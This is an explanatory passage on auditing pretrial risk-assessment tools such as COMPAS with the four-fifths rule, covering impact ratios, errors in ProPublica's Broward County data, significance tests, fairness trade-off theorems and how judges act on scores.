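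The 80 per cent threshold came from a panel of 32 specialists that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971 to write guidelines on employment tests. Dan Biddle recounts in *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2006) that one camp wanted 70 per cent, another wanted 90, and the panel chose the midpoint. Some members would have preferred a statistical test, but the Commission's field staff had no practical way to run one. The threshold was therefore a compromise about when an official should start asking questions, and nobody derived it from a theory of how much inequality is fair.

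The EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers from 1979, explains the calculation. Each group's selection rate is the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate, and a ratio below 0.8 indicates adverse impact. In the agencies' example, an employer hires 60 per cent of white applicants, 51 per cent of Black applicants, 48 per cent of Hispanic applicants and 45 per cent of American Indian applicants. The impact ratios for the last three groups are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Because the Hispanic ratio is exactly 0.8, the rule indicates adverse impact only for American Indian applicants.

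### Deciding what to count

In hiring, selection means getting the job, but an auditor of a risk tool first has to decide what counts as selection. It could be a low-risk score, a recommendation to release the defendant, or the judge's order. The table shows invented figures for a county that scored 1,000 Black and 1,000 white defendants.

| Event counted as selection | Black defendants | White defendants | Impact ratio |
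|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk score | 420 | 600 | 0.70 |
| Recommendation to release | 700 | 850 | 0.82 |
| Judge's order to release | 640 | 860 | 0.74 |

The scores fail the four-fifths rule. The recommendations pass, because this county's release conditions matrix also recommends release for many people with medium scores. The orders fail, because judges overrode the recommendation more often to the disadvantage of Black defendants. An auditor who counted only the orders would blame the tool for the effect of the judges' overrides. The recommendation is usually the best measure of the tool as the county has configured it, while the order more directly reflects the harm to defendants. It makes sense to calculate all three ratios and report where the gap widens.

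Under the Guidelines, if the whole selection process has no adverse impact, the agencies will not usually examine its parts. This is known as the "bottom line" approach. The Supreme Court refused to turn it into a defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut had required candidates for supervisor to pass a written exam. The pass rate was 54 per cent for Black candidates and 80 per cent for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the Black candidates and 14 per cent of the white ones. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the final figures did not excuse the exam, because Title VII protects the individuals whom the exam had shut out. By the same reasoning, a county should not excuse skewed scores on the ground that its judges correct for them on average, since some defendants will have come before a judge who did not.

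The auditor can use everyone the tool scored as the denominator, but this excludes people whom police cited instead of booking and people who paid scheduled bail before the hearing. The EEOC treats the way an employer identifies candidates as a selection procedure in its own right. Similarly, a court auditor needs to separately compare these earlier decisions across groups, because a ratio based only on scored defendants doesn't measure disparities in who gets scored.

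Next, the auditor should choose a cut-off score at which the defendant's treatment changes, such as the score above which the matrix stops recommending release without supervision. Almost any tool passes if the cut-off is high enough, because nearly everyone in every group then gets the favourable result. If treatment changes at several scores, the auditor should compute a ratio for each.

The Guidelines compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the one that has the highest rate. An employer need not calculate the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the labour force or of the applicants. It also need not compare combinations such as Black men and white women, because the agencies thought that a neutral test with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to affect a subgroup. This is a weak assumption. If a tool rates 80 per cent of Black women and white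 men as low-risk, but only 40 per cent of Black men and white women, and the subgroups are equal in size, the low-risk rate is 60 per cent for each race and each sex. The tool passes even though Black men are rated low-risk half as often as white men. Court auditors should check the subgroups, especially for a tool like COMPAS that has separate norms for each sex.

The last choice is the period the ratio covers. The Guidelines call for an annual calculation, but a small county may need to combine several years to have enough cases. Combining data from before and after a change to the tool can distort the ratio. Suppose a county rated 40 per cent of both groups as low-risk until July, then raised its cut-off and rated 70 per cent of both groups as low-risk. If 80 per cent of the year's Black defendants came before the change and 80 per cent of the white defendants came after it, the annual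 rates would be 46 and 64 per cent. The ratio would be 0.72, even though the two groups had equal rates both before and after the change.

### COMPAS in Broward County

The best-known data on a risk tool come from Broward County, Florida. In 2016 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, used public records requests to obtain COMPAS scores for more than 11,000 pretrial defendants from 2013 and 2014. It matched the scores to later arrests and published the files. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019), the data became perhaps the most widely used in research on algorithmic fairness.

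ProPublica based its argument about bias on COMPAS's errors, but its counts can also be used to compute the impact ratio. In ProPublica's two-year general recidivism data, COMPAS rated 1,522 of 3,696 Black defendants and 1,600 of 2,454 white defendants as low-risk (deciles 1 to 4).

- Black favourable rate: 1,522 ÷ 3,696 = 41.2 per cent
- White favourable rate: 1,600 ÷ 2,454 = 65.2 per cent
- Ratio: 41.2 ÷ 65.2 = 0.63

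Barenstein used the same file and found the same group sizes. Of the 7,214 people in the file, 3,897 were rated low-risk. Excluding Black and white defendants leaves 1,064 people, of whom 775 (73 per cent) were rated low-risk, so white defendants did not have the highest favourable rate. The figure of 0.63 compares Black defendants with white defendants. The Guidelines call for a comparison with the group that has the highest rate, which would give a lower ratio.

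For some of its analysis, ProPublica used a narrower file of 6,172 people, which excluded, among others, those whose screening was more than 30 days from the arrest. The notebook that Jeff Larson and colleagues published with the 2016 investigation breaks this file down by race and decile, so the ratio can be calculated at both of the tool's cut-offs. The table leaves out 31 Asian and 11 Native American defendants, who together make up less than 1 per cent of the file.

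| Group | People | Low-risk | Black rate ÷ this rate | Low or medium risk | Black rate ÷ this rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3,175 | 42.4% | – | 73.4% | – |
| White | 2,103 | 66.9% | 0.63 | 89.4% | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 509 | 72.3% | 0.59 | 90.8% | 0.81 |
| Other | 343 | 79.6% | 0.53 | 93.6% | 0.78 |

If only a low-risk score counts as favourable, COMPAS fails the rule by a wide margin against every comparator group. If any score below high-risk also counts, the same scores pass against white and Hispanic defendants and narrowly fail against the "other" group. A finding should not depend on that group, because it is a leftover category of people with little in common. Hispanic defendants are the better comparator, and the ratios against them are 0.59 under the first definition and 0.81 under the second.

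The right cut-off depends on how Broward's judges treated a medium score. ProPublica grouped medium with high. Barenstein says it is unclear how much judges relied on the scores when setting bail, but cites work by the economist Bo Cowgill that found a non-trivial effect at the boundaries between categories. If judges denied defendants release because they scored medium rather than low, the lower cut-off matters and 0.59 is the figure to report. A vendor who wanted a pass would prefer the higher cut-off, so the auditor should choose one based on the county's written policy before seeing any results by race.

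### The error in the two-year file

ProPublica's file has a flaw that went unnoticed for three years. Its arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so ProPublica could follow someone for a full two years only if they were screened with COMPAS by 1 April 2014. ProPublica applied this limit to people with no new offence, but not to people who had reoffended. Barenstein found that the file therefore contains 998 people screened after the limit, all of them recidivists.

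The extra cases in the published file raise the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent overall, from 43 to 51 per cent for Black defendants, and from 30 to 39 per cent for white defendants. Northpointe used the same file in its reply to ProPublica and missed the mistake, as did other researchers. Any study that took Broward's base rates from this file used figures that were too high.

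The impact ratio is much less sensitive to the error because it does not use the outcome. The error still affects it slightly by changing the mix of people in the file. Of the 998 extra people, 62 per cent had medium or high scores, compared with 43 per cent of those who belonged there. Barenstein did not calculate impact ratios, but the corrected rates by race are enough for an estimate. Without the extra cases, COMPAS rated roughly 43 per cent of Black defendants and 68 per cent of white defendants as low-risk. Both rates are slightly higher than before, but the ratio is still about 0.63.

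An auditor who wants only the impact ratio has no reason to use the two-year file. Testing predictions requires following people for two years, but an auditor can compare favourable rates with only each person's group and score. ProPublica's full file of 11,757 pretrial defendants is better suited to this because it does not select people by what happened to them afterwards. Officials in any county can calculate the ratio within weeks of adopting a tool, long before they know who was rearrested.

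### Counting releases or detentions

Suppose a county releases 95 per cent of white defendants and 80 per cent of Black defendants. The impact ratio is 80 ÷ 95 = 0.84, so the county passes the four-fifths rule. It detains the other 5 per cent of white defendants and 20 per cent of Black defendants, so a Black defendant is four times as likely to stay in jail.

Both calculations are correct. They give different results because a ratio depends on the size of the rates as well as the gap between them, and 15 points is a small fraction of 95 but three times 5. When the bad outcome is rare, a tool can pass the four-fifths rule despite very large differences in how often each group experiences it. If a county detains 5 per cent of the better-treated group, it can detain up to 24 per cent of the other group and still pass, because the ratio of release rates is 76 ÷ 95 = 0.80. If it detains nobody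 in the better-treated group, it can detain a fifth of the other. When the good outcome is rare, a tool can fail over a very small difference. Release rates of 3 and 4 per cent give a failing ratio of 0.75, although the groups' experience is almost the same.

Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) point out in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* that someone must tell the software which outcome is the good one before it can calculate the ratio, and that swapping the two outcomes generally produces a different number. The good outcome is obvious in hiring but can be less so in court, as when a high score leads to a place in treatment.

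The rule refers to selection rates, so a literal reading counts releases. But the agencies recognised that when few people are rejected, the ratio of selection rates can be close to one even if one group is rejected much more often, and they addressed this through the exception for smaller gaps. In an EEOC example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which is assumed to disqualify 10 per cent of Hispanic people and 4 per cent of non-Hispanic white people nationwide. The selection rates are 90 and 96 per cent, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. The agencies said they would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

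This example resembles a bail hearing, where most defendants are released and an arrest record counts against a defendant. An auditor who reported only the 0.84 would follow the formula but ignore its authors' instructions for applying it. The report to the county should give both rates for each group, both ratios and the difference in percentage points. The difference is the easiest to convert into a number of people. In this county, a 15-point gap means that for every 1,000 Black defendants, 150 more are jailed than would be at the white rate.

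### Whether chance could explain the gap

A ratio of 0.75 might come from 100 cases or 100,000, and the four-fifths rule treats them alike. A significance test asks how often a gap at least this large would arise by luck if the groups' underlying rates were equal. For two groups of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂ with favourable rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual test statistic is

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

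where *p* is the favourable rate for both groups combined. The bottom of the fraction is the standard error, the typical size of a gap due to chance alone, so *z* is the observed gap measured in standard errors. Values beyond about 1.96 in either direction arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, which is the conventional limit.

Suppose a small county rates 20 of 40 Black defendants and 40 of 60 white defendants as low-risk. The rates are 50 and 67 per cent, and the ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule. The combined rate is 60 per cent, the standard error of the difference is 0.10, and *z* is 0.167 ÷ 0.10, or about 1.67. A gap this large would appear by chance roughly one time in ten, so the result is not statistically significant.

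A large county that rates 51 per cent of 10,000 Black defendants and 60 per cent of 10,000 white defendants as low-risk has a ratio of 0.85 and passes, even though the gap affects 900 people. The standard error of the difference in rates is only 0.007 and *z* is about 12.8, so chance is not a credible explanation. The evidence of a disparity is much stronger here than in the small county, which failed on weak evidence.

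In Broward County the two tests agree at the lower cut-off. The shares rated low-risk are 41.2 and 65.2 per cent, which gives a *z* of about 18 and a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 0.60 to 0.66. At the higher cut-off the ratio relative to white defendants is 0.82, with an interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.84. That gap is also far too large to be due to chance, but the ratio passes the four-fifths rule so narrowly that the lower end of its interval is at the threshold.

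The EEOC offers a simpler check for very small numbers. Suppose an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for rates of 20 and 15 per cent and a ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher. When changing a single decision would reverse the result, the agencies do not assume adverse impact unless the pattern continues over time. An auditor can apply this test to a courthouse's records without any statistics. For numbers this small, Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly, is more reliable than the *z* formula.

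### Two or three standard deviations

Courts learned this approach from two Supreme Court decisions in 1977. In *Castaneda v. Partida*, a man convicted of a crime in Hidalgo County, Texas, argued that the county had kept Mexican Americans off its grand juries. Mexican Americans made up 79.1 per cent of the county's population. Over 11 years the county had summoned 870 people for grand jury service, so a random draw would have included about 688 Mexican Americans, but only 339 were summoned. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count usually strays from its expected value, was about 12, so the shortfall was about 29 standard deviations. In a footnote, the Court said that a gap greater than "two or three standard deviations" would make a social scientist doubt that the draw was random.

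The Court used the same measure in *Hazelwood School District v. United States*, which concerned a suburban district near St. Louis. Over two school years the district hired 405 teachers, 15 of them Black. If the relevant labour market included the city of St. Louis, 15.4 per cent of its teachers were Black, so the expected number of Black hires was about 62 and the shortfall was more than six standard deviations. Without the city, 5.7 per cent were Black, the expected number was 23, and the shortfall was less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right. A significance test cannot settle that question, or whether a medium score in Broward County counts as favourable.

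Two standard deviations correspond roughly to the 5 per cent limit, while a gap of three or more would arise by chance about once in 370 draws. The Court said "two or three" and never chose a point within that wide range. Both cases concerned intentional discrimination, where an improbable pattern helps to show that somebody caused it. Lower courts later applied the test to disparate impact, where it shows that there is a gap to explain but not that the gap is large enough to matter. If a state rated 69 per cent of 100,000 Black defendants and 70 per cent of 100,000 white defendants as low-risk, *z* would be almost 5 and the ratio 0.99. For this reason, the Guidelines require a gap smaller than the four-fifths threshold to have practical as well as statistical significance.

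### From rule of thumb to software metric

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, brought the rule into machine learning. They took a data set with a protected attribute *X*, such as race, and a yes-or-no outcome *C*. By their definition, the data set has disparate impact if

$$\frac{\Pr(C=\text{YES}\mid X=0)}{\Pr(C=\text{YES}\mid X=1)} \le 0.8$$

where *X* = 1 is the majority group and *X* = 0 the minority. The left side is one group's favourable rate divided by the other's, as in the Guidelines. But the comparator is now the majority group instead of the group with the highest rate. In Broward County this would cause trouble twice over. Black defendants are the largest group in the file, so a literal reading would put them in the denominator and the ratio would come out at 1.58, an apparent pass. With white defendants as the default group,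 the definition gives 0.63 and misses the higher rate among Hispanic defendants. Feldman and colleagues also acknowledged in a footnote that their definition ignores statistical significance.

Feldman and colleagues used this definition to connect the rule to a familiar question in computer science, how accurately one can guess a person's race from other information. Suppose someone guesses that every low-risk defendant in Broward County is white and everyone else is Black. This guess is wrong for 41.2 per cent of Black defendants and 34.8 per cent of white defendants, an average error of 38 per cent. Tossing a coin would be wrong half the time. Feldman and colleagues proved that an impact ratio of 0.8 corresponds to an average error of ½ − *β*/8, where *β* is the minority group's favourable rate. For Broward's Black defendants, this is about 45 per cent. The actual error is lower, so the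 risk category reveals more about race than a tool with an impact ratio of exactly 0.8 would.

Auditors can use the formula to check data before anyone builds a tool. If even the best predictor of race from the inputs has a higher error than the formula gives, no tool using those inputs can have an impact ratio of 0.8 or below at the minority group's specified rate of favourable results. The guarantee becomes less useful as that rate falls, because the required error approaches that of a coin toss. The paper also proposes altering the inputs until race is hard to predict, which raises separate problems for a court.

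Watkins and colleagues object that this definition gives a regulator's rule of thumb a role it never had. In the Guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is "evidence" of adverse impact for certain federal agencies making decisions about employment. The machine-learning version uses the ratio to define disparate impact in any kind of decision. A court hearing an employment case would require much more, including a defensible comparison population and a suitable statistical test. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to win such a case, and courts give more weight to significance tests because their results are more consistent.

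The definition spread through free software that developers use to check their models. Watkins and colleagues counted at least 600,000 downloads of such toolkits by February 2022. The documentation for one, Audit-AI, described a ratio of 0.80 as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Another, Aequitas, also applied a range of 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates, for which the Guidelines set no threshold. Microsoft's Fairlearn had no suggested threshold, but a data scientist who looked for one there used the one in IBM's toolkit instead. A county that buys a risk tool may well receive a report from such software marked "pass".

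The objection is right about the law, but judges do use the rule as a reference point, even if they do not treat it as decisive. In *Teal*, the Supreme Court noted that the exam's pass rates fell short of the 80 per cent standard, and nobody disputed that the exam had a disparate impact. The objection applies mainly to people who present the ratio as a legal verdict.

Asked whether the four-fifths rule tolerates up to 20 per cent discrimination, the EEOC answered that the rule only provides a basis for "drawing an initial inference and for requiring additional information". It is useful to courts as an initial screen because a public defender or a county clerk can calculate the ratio by hand from a table of scores. The threshold was also fixed decades ago, so neither the vendor nor its critics can choose one to suit the results.

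The rule can also catch problems that significance tests miss. The EEOC preferred it partly because a test on a small sample will often fail to confirm even a large, real difference. Most counties are small. In the county with 40 Black and 60 white defendants, officials who relied only on a significance test would have no reason to look further, but the ratio of 0.75 is a reason to keep watching. If the rates stayed the same for four years, the county would have 160 and 240 cases, the ratio would still be 0.75, and *z* would have doubled to 3.3. By then, the tool would have scored 400 people before an official who waited for significance asked why the groups' results differed.

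## Finding what causes the disparity

An impact ratio measures a gap but doesn't identify its cause. In an employment case, the plaintiff has to name the practice that produces the gap, and Watkins and colleagues describe the first stage of a claim as requiring both statistical evidence and a causal link. The ratio of 0.63 for COMPAS in Broward County is only the statistical evidence. The groups' scores may differ because police recorded new arrests more often in one group, because the tool makes different mistakes about each group, or both. Judges can then widen or narrow the gap when they act on the scores. An auditor has to separate these causes before recommending changes, because a county can't close a gap caused by judges overriding the tool's recommendations by rewriting its points table.

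### Tracing the gap to one item

A points table makes some of this easy, because the total is a sum. Each item's contribution to the gap in average totals is its points multiplied by the difference in the share of each group that receives them. Suppose 40 per cent of a county's Black defendants and 25 per cent of its white defendants have a pending charge. The PSA gives three points for a pending charge, so the item adds 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 points to the average gap. If the whole gap is 0.9 points, pending charges account for half of it.

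A defendant's treatment changes only when the total crosses a cut-off, so averages are not enough. The auditor should also rescore every case without the item, move the cut-off so that the tool still rates the same share of all defendants as low-risk, and recompute the impact ratio. If the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the item is a good candidate for the "particular practice" that the 1991 Act requires. Whether the item predicts missed hearings well enough to keep is a separate question.

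It is harder to find which part of COMPAS causes a disparity because outsiders do not have the full formula. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* used a statistical model to predict which defendants scored above low-risk, and found that age mattered most. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely to score above low-risk as middle-aged defendants of the same sex and race with the same number of prior offences and the same later record. A group with more young defendants will therefore have higher scores on average. But the model did not include the tool's questions about criminal associates or drug involvement, so it could not measure how much of the racial gap those questions produced. An auditor without the formula may have to treat the whole tool as the practice in question.

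### Base rates and a perfect predictor

Imagine a tool that never makes a mistake. It rates as low-risk everyone who will have no new recorded arrest within two years, and it rates everyone else higher. Each group's favourable rate is then one minus its base rate, and the impact ratio is

$$\frac{1-p_b}{1-p_w}$$

where *p_b* and *p_w* are the base rates for Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's two-year file, 1,795 of 3,696 Black defendants and 1,488 of 2,454 white defendants had no new arrest. The favourable rates would be 48.6 and 60.6 per cent, and the ratio 0.801, so a flawless tool would pass the four-fifths rule by a hair.

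That file contains the 998 extra recidivists whom Barenstein identified, and his corrected counts by race allow a better calculation.

| | ProPublica's file | Corrected file |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with no new arrest | 1,795 of 3,696 (48.6%) | 1,795 of 3,139 (57.2%) |
| White defendants with no new arrest | 1,488 of 2,454 (60.6%) | 1,488 of 2,132 (69.8%) |
| Impact ratio of a perfect predictor | 0.80 | 0.82 |
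| Impact ratio of COMPAS | 0.63 | 0.64 |

The perfect predictor still passes only narrowly. With a white base rate of 30.2 per cent, it would fail if the Black base rate exceeded 44.2 per cent, and the corrected Black rate is 42.8 per cent.

A rule that compares raw favourable rates cannot distinguish a faulty tool from an accurate one applied to groups with different records. Chouldechova set aside the requirement of equal rates for this reason. She thought the requirement suited hiring and admissions, where the law may favour proportional results, but found it hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

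Base rates explain only about half of Broward's gap. In the corrected file, COMPAS rated 56.5 per cent of Black defendants above low-risk, but 42.8 per cent had a new arrest, an excess of 13.7 percentage points. Among white defendants the figures were 31.8 and 30.2 per cent, an excess of 1.6 points. Of the 24.7-point gap in favourable rates, the difference in base rates accounts for 12.6 points, and the larger excess for Black defendants accounts for the remaining 12.1.

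A cut-off can magnify a difference in base rates even when every estimate is right, so the 12.1 points alone do not establish bias. Suppose a tool uses only race, and gives every Black defendant a 43 per cent chance of rearrest and every white defendant a 30 per cent chance. Both estimates match the records. If the county sets its cut-off at 40 per cent, the tool rates every Black defendant high-risk and every white defendant low-risk, and the impact ratio is zero. At 45 per cent, it rates everyone low-risk and the ratio is one. In this case the practices to challenge are the cut-off and the decision to use a tool that doesn't distinguish between defendants of the same race.

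### What a recorded arrest measures

Courts care about whether a defendant commits another crime, but the files record only whether police made another arrest. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest on file may have reoffended without getting caught. If police catch offenders in one group more often, that group's recorded base rate will be too high relative to the other's.

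Suppose 60 per cent of both groups in Broward committed a new offence within two years, and police caught 71 per cent of the Black offenders and 50 per cent of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be 43 and 30 per cent, the same as in the corrected file. A perfect predictor of arrest would then have an impact ratio of 0.82, even though both groups had offended at the same rate. Nobody knows the true detection rates, and the file is equally consistent with a real difference in offending. The perfect-predictor calculation therefore shows how much of the gap *recorded* outcomes can account for, but it does not prove that the groups differ in dangerousness.

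An auditor can test the label, the outcome recorded for each past case, by calculating each racial group's base rate separately for different kinds of offence. Arrests for drug possession depend heavily on where police patrol and whom they search, while arrests for robbery more often begin with a victim's report. If the racial difference in base rates shrinks sharply when possession arrests are left out, policing becomes a more likely explanation for the difference. Missed hearings are a label less affected by policing than either kind of arrest, because the court itself records them.

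Errors in matching records also affect the label. ProPublica matched scores to arrest records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. An audit should check whether such errors are more common in one group, for instance because more of its members share a surname.

### The tool's errors

A false positive is a defendant rated above low-risk who has no new arrest, and a false negative is a defendant rated low-risk who has one. The false positive rate is the share of people *without* a new arrest whom the tool rated above low-risk. The false negative rate is the share of people *with* a new arrest whom it rated low-risk. A third measure, the positive predictive value, groups people by score instead of outcome. It is the share of people rated above low-risk who had a new arrest.

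The figures below come from Barenstein's corrected counts, with medium and high scores both treated as above low-risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest, rated above low-risk | 969 | 330 |
| New arrest, rated low-risk | 375 | 314 |
| No new arrest, rated above low-risk | 805 | 349 |
| No new arrest, rated low-risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| **False positive rate** | **44.8%** | **23.5%** |
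| **False negative rate** | **27.9%** | **48.8%** |
| **Positive predictive value** | **54.6%** | **48.6%** |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score above low-risk. Among those with a new arrest, white defendants were much more likely to have a low-risk score. This finding holds after Barenstein's correction. The correction removed only people with a new arrest, so the false positive rates did not change, and the false negative rates hardly changed.

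Northpointe responded by citing the predictive values, the shares of defendants with scores above low-risk who had a new arrest. These were 63 per cent for Black defendants and 59 per cent for white defendants in the original file, so in Northpointe's view such a score meant roughly the same thing whatever the defendant's race. The correction lowers both values and widens the difference to six points. Black defendants with these scores still had a new arrest somewhat more often, so this measure gives no sign that COMPAS overstated their recorded risk relative to white defendants.

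Differences in criminal history explain part of the gap in false positive rates. Chouldechova looked only at Broward defendants without a new arrest, so the flaw in ProPublica's file does not affect her result. The odds of a score above low-risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, number of prior offences and the seriousness of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high. The gap also persisted among people with few or no prior offences. Something else separates the groups, and an auditor with access to the formula should look for it among the tool's other questions.

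Some errors are unrelated to unequal base rates. ProPublica estimated that 47.5 per cent of women rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 per cent of men with the same rating. The tool was therefore not calibrated by sex. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it, and an auditor could attribute the disparity to that decision.

### Why the two measures conflict

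ProPublica and Northpointe were each right about their chosen measures. Chouldechova proved that an imperfect tool cannot satisfy both measures when base rates differ between groups. The proof uses only the counts in a table like the one above.

Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Write FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV for the positive predictive value. The group has *pN* people with a new arrest, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. It wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR of the others. Among all the people it flags, the wrong ones outnumber or fall short of the right ones in the proportion (1 − PPV) to PPV. Therefore

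$$\frac{(1-p)\,\text{FPR}}{p\,(1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

For Black defendants in Broward, the three factors are 0.749, 0.831 and 0.721, and their product is 0.448, the false positive rate in the table. For white defendants they are 0.433, 1.058 and 0.512, which gives 0.235.

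Suppose someone redesigns the tool so that both groups have the same predictive value and the same false negative rate. Only the first factor then differs between the groups, so the Black false positive rate must be 0.749 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73 times the white one. The observed multiple is 1.91, so most of the imbalance that ProPublica reported would remain in any imperfect tool that met those two conditions on these records.

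A designer could instead equalise the false positive rates, but then either the false negative rates or the predictive values would have to differ between the groups. If COMPAS had the white predictive value of 48.6 per cent for both groups and the Black false positive rate fell to 23.5 per cent, the Black false negative rate would have to rise from 28 to 70 per cent. The tool would then rate as low-risk seven in ten of the Black defendants who were later arrested again. Chouldechova reached almost the same false negative rate from the uncorrected data. She suggested that it may sometimes be better to let the predictive values differ, for example by using different cut-offs for each group. A court that used different cut-offs would be treating defendants differently by race.

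Her identity concerns a single cut-off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a parallel result for scores that are probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that among people with a score of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent have the outcome.
- People who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
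- People who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the tool predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Let *y* be the average score of people with a new arrest and *x* the average score of people without one. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and therefore *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*). If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which is perfect prediction. With Broward's base rates and *y* at 60 per cent, *x* would have to be 30 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants.

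Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only when one of the two exceptions nearly holds, so relaxing the conditions slightly does not remove the conflict. The result applies to judges' estimates too, so a county that abandoned its tool because of unequal error rates would face the same conflict in its judges' predictions.

These theorems only rule out certain combinations of equalities, so they are not the complete defence that vendors sometimes claim. They set no minimum size for the errors, and a more accurate tool could reduce both error rates for everyone. They also apply only to outcomes as recorded, so if unequal policing created the difference in base rates, the conflict between the equalities comes partly from the records. An auditor should report the predictive values and both error rates for each group, and compare the gap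 in error rates with the gap that base rates alone would produce, as with 1.91 and 1.73 above.

### What judges do with a score

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of large urban courts, reports that bail hearings last two to five minutes. Even with so little time, many judges do not follow risk scores closely. Brandon Garrett and John Monahan recount in *Judging Risk* that, in litigation over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that the county's judges had departed from pretrial staff's release recommendations as much as 66 per cent of the time.

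The most detailed evidence of what happens by race comes from Kentucky. A 2011 law, House Bill 463, directed judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail. Judges could override this default if they gave a reason (*Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, *Kentucky Law Journal*). The economist Megan Stevenson studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set bail quite differently at first, but the number of people released rose only slightly. The Intercept (2020) reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the beginning of 2016, and that judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores.

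Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she allowed for different trends across the state's regions. In 2019 the economist Alex Albright looked more closely at decisions to override the recommendation and found that judges were more likely to set cash bail against it when a moderate-risk defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges had read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants.

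These findings can both be true because Albright measured whether judges required money bail, Stevenson measured whether people stayed in jail, and some defendants pay and go home. Statewide figures also combine judges in rural, mostly white counties with judges in cities. If rural judges follow a new rule more readily, white defendants benefit more from it even when no judge treats the races differently. An auditor should therefore compare overrides within the same court and the same risk category.

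In the invented county from the earlier example, the tool recommended release for 700 of 1,000 Black defendants and 850 of 1,000 white defendants, and judges released 640 and 860. Suppose the judges detained 90 of the 700 Black defendants recommended for release (13 per cent) and 30 of the 850 white ones (4 per cent). Suppose they also released 30 of the 300 other Black defendants and 40 of the 150 other white defendants, for leniency rates of 10 and 27 per cent. These differences would be grounds to investigate the overrides as a separate practice. They would not prove that judges treated like cases differently, since Black and white defendants with the same recommendation may differ in ways that matter for release.

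In Virginia, judges sentencing people for drug, theft and fraud felonies have had risk scores since the early 2000s, partly to divert low-risk people from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argued from case studies of Virginia and Kentucky that a tool's effects depend crucially on how judges use it. In later work on Virginia, they found that high scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones, but that judges were often lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, whereas a risk tool counts it against the defendant. The disparity in sentences can therefore differ from the disparity in scores for reasons unrelated to race, and an auditor who assumes that judges follow the tool will misjudge its effects when simulating them.

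### Comparing defendants of equal risk

When judges release Black defendants at a lower rate, they may be responding to a real difference in risk. Testing this requires comparing release rates for Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. But nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved, and the records of released defendants cover only those whom judges considered safest.

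Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, worked around this problem using 595,186 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The city assigned its 268 bail judges to shifts by rotation, so within a given court and period, chance largely determined which judge a defendant faced. Some judges were much more lenient than others, even though they saw similar defendants.

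If a judge released every defendant, the rate of misconduct (a missed hearing or a new arrest) among that judge's defendants would be the true rate for the whole group. No judge did, but several came fairly close. Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people the judge released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100 per cent. Their main estimate was that 34.6 per cent of all white defendants and 43.6 per cent of all Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

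These two numbers are enough to calculate release rates for people of equal risk, without knowing which detained people would have committed misconduct. The release rate among people who would behave well if released is the share of the group that judges released and who behaved well, divided by the share who would behave well if released. The same calculation works for people who would commit misconduct. The last two rows of the table show the results for the study's citywide rates.

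| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released before trial | 76.7% | 69.5% |
| Released and committed misconduct | 20.4% | 23.1% |
| Released and did not | 56.3% | 46.4% |
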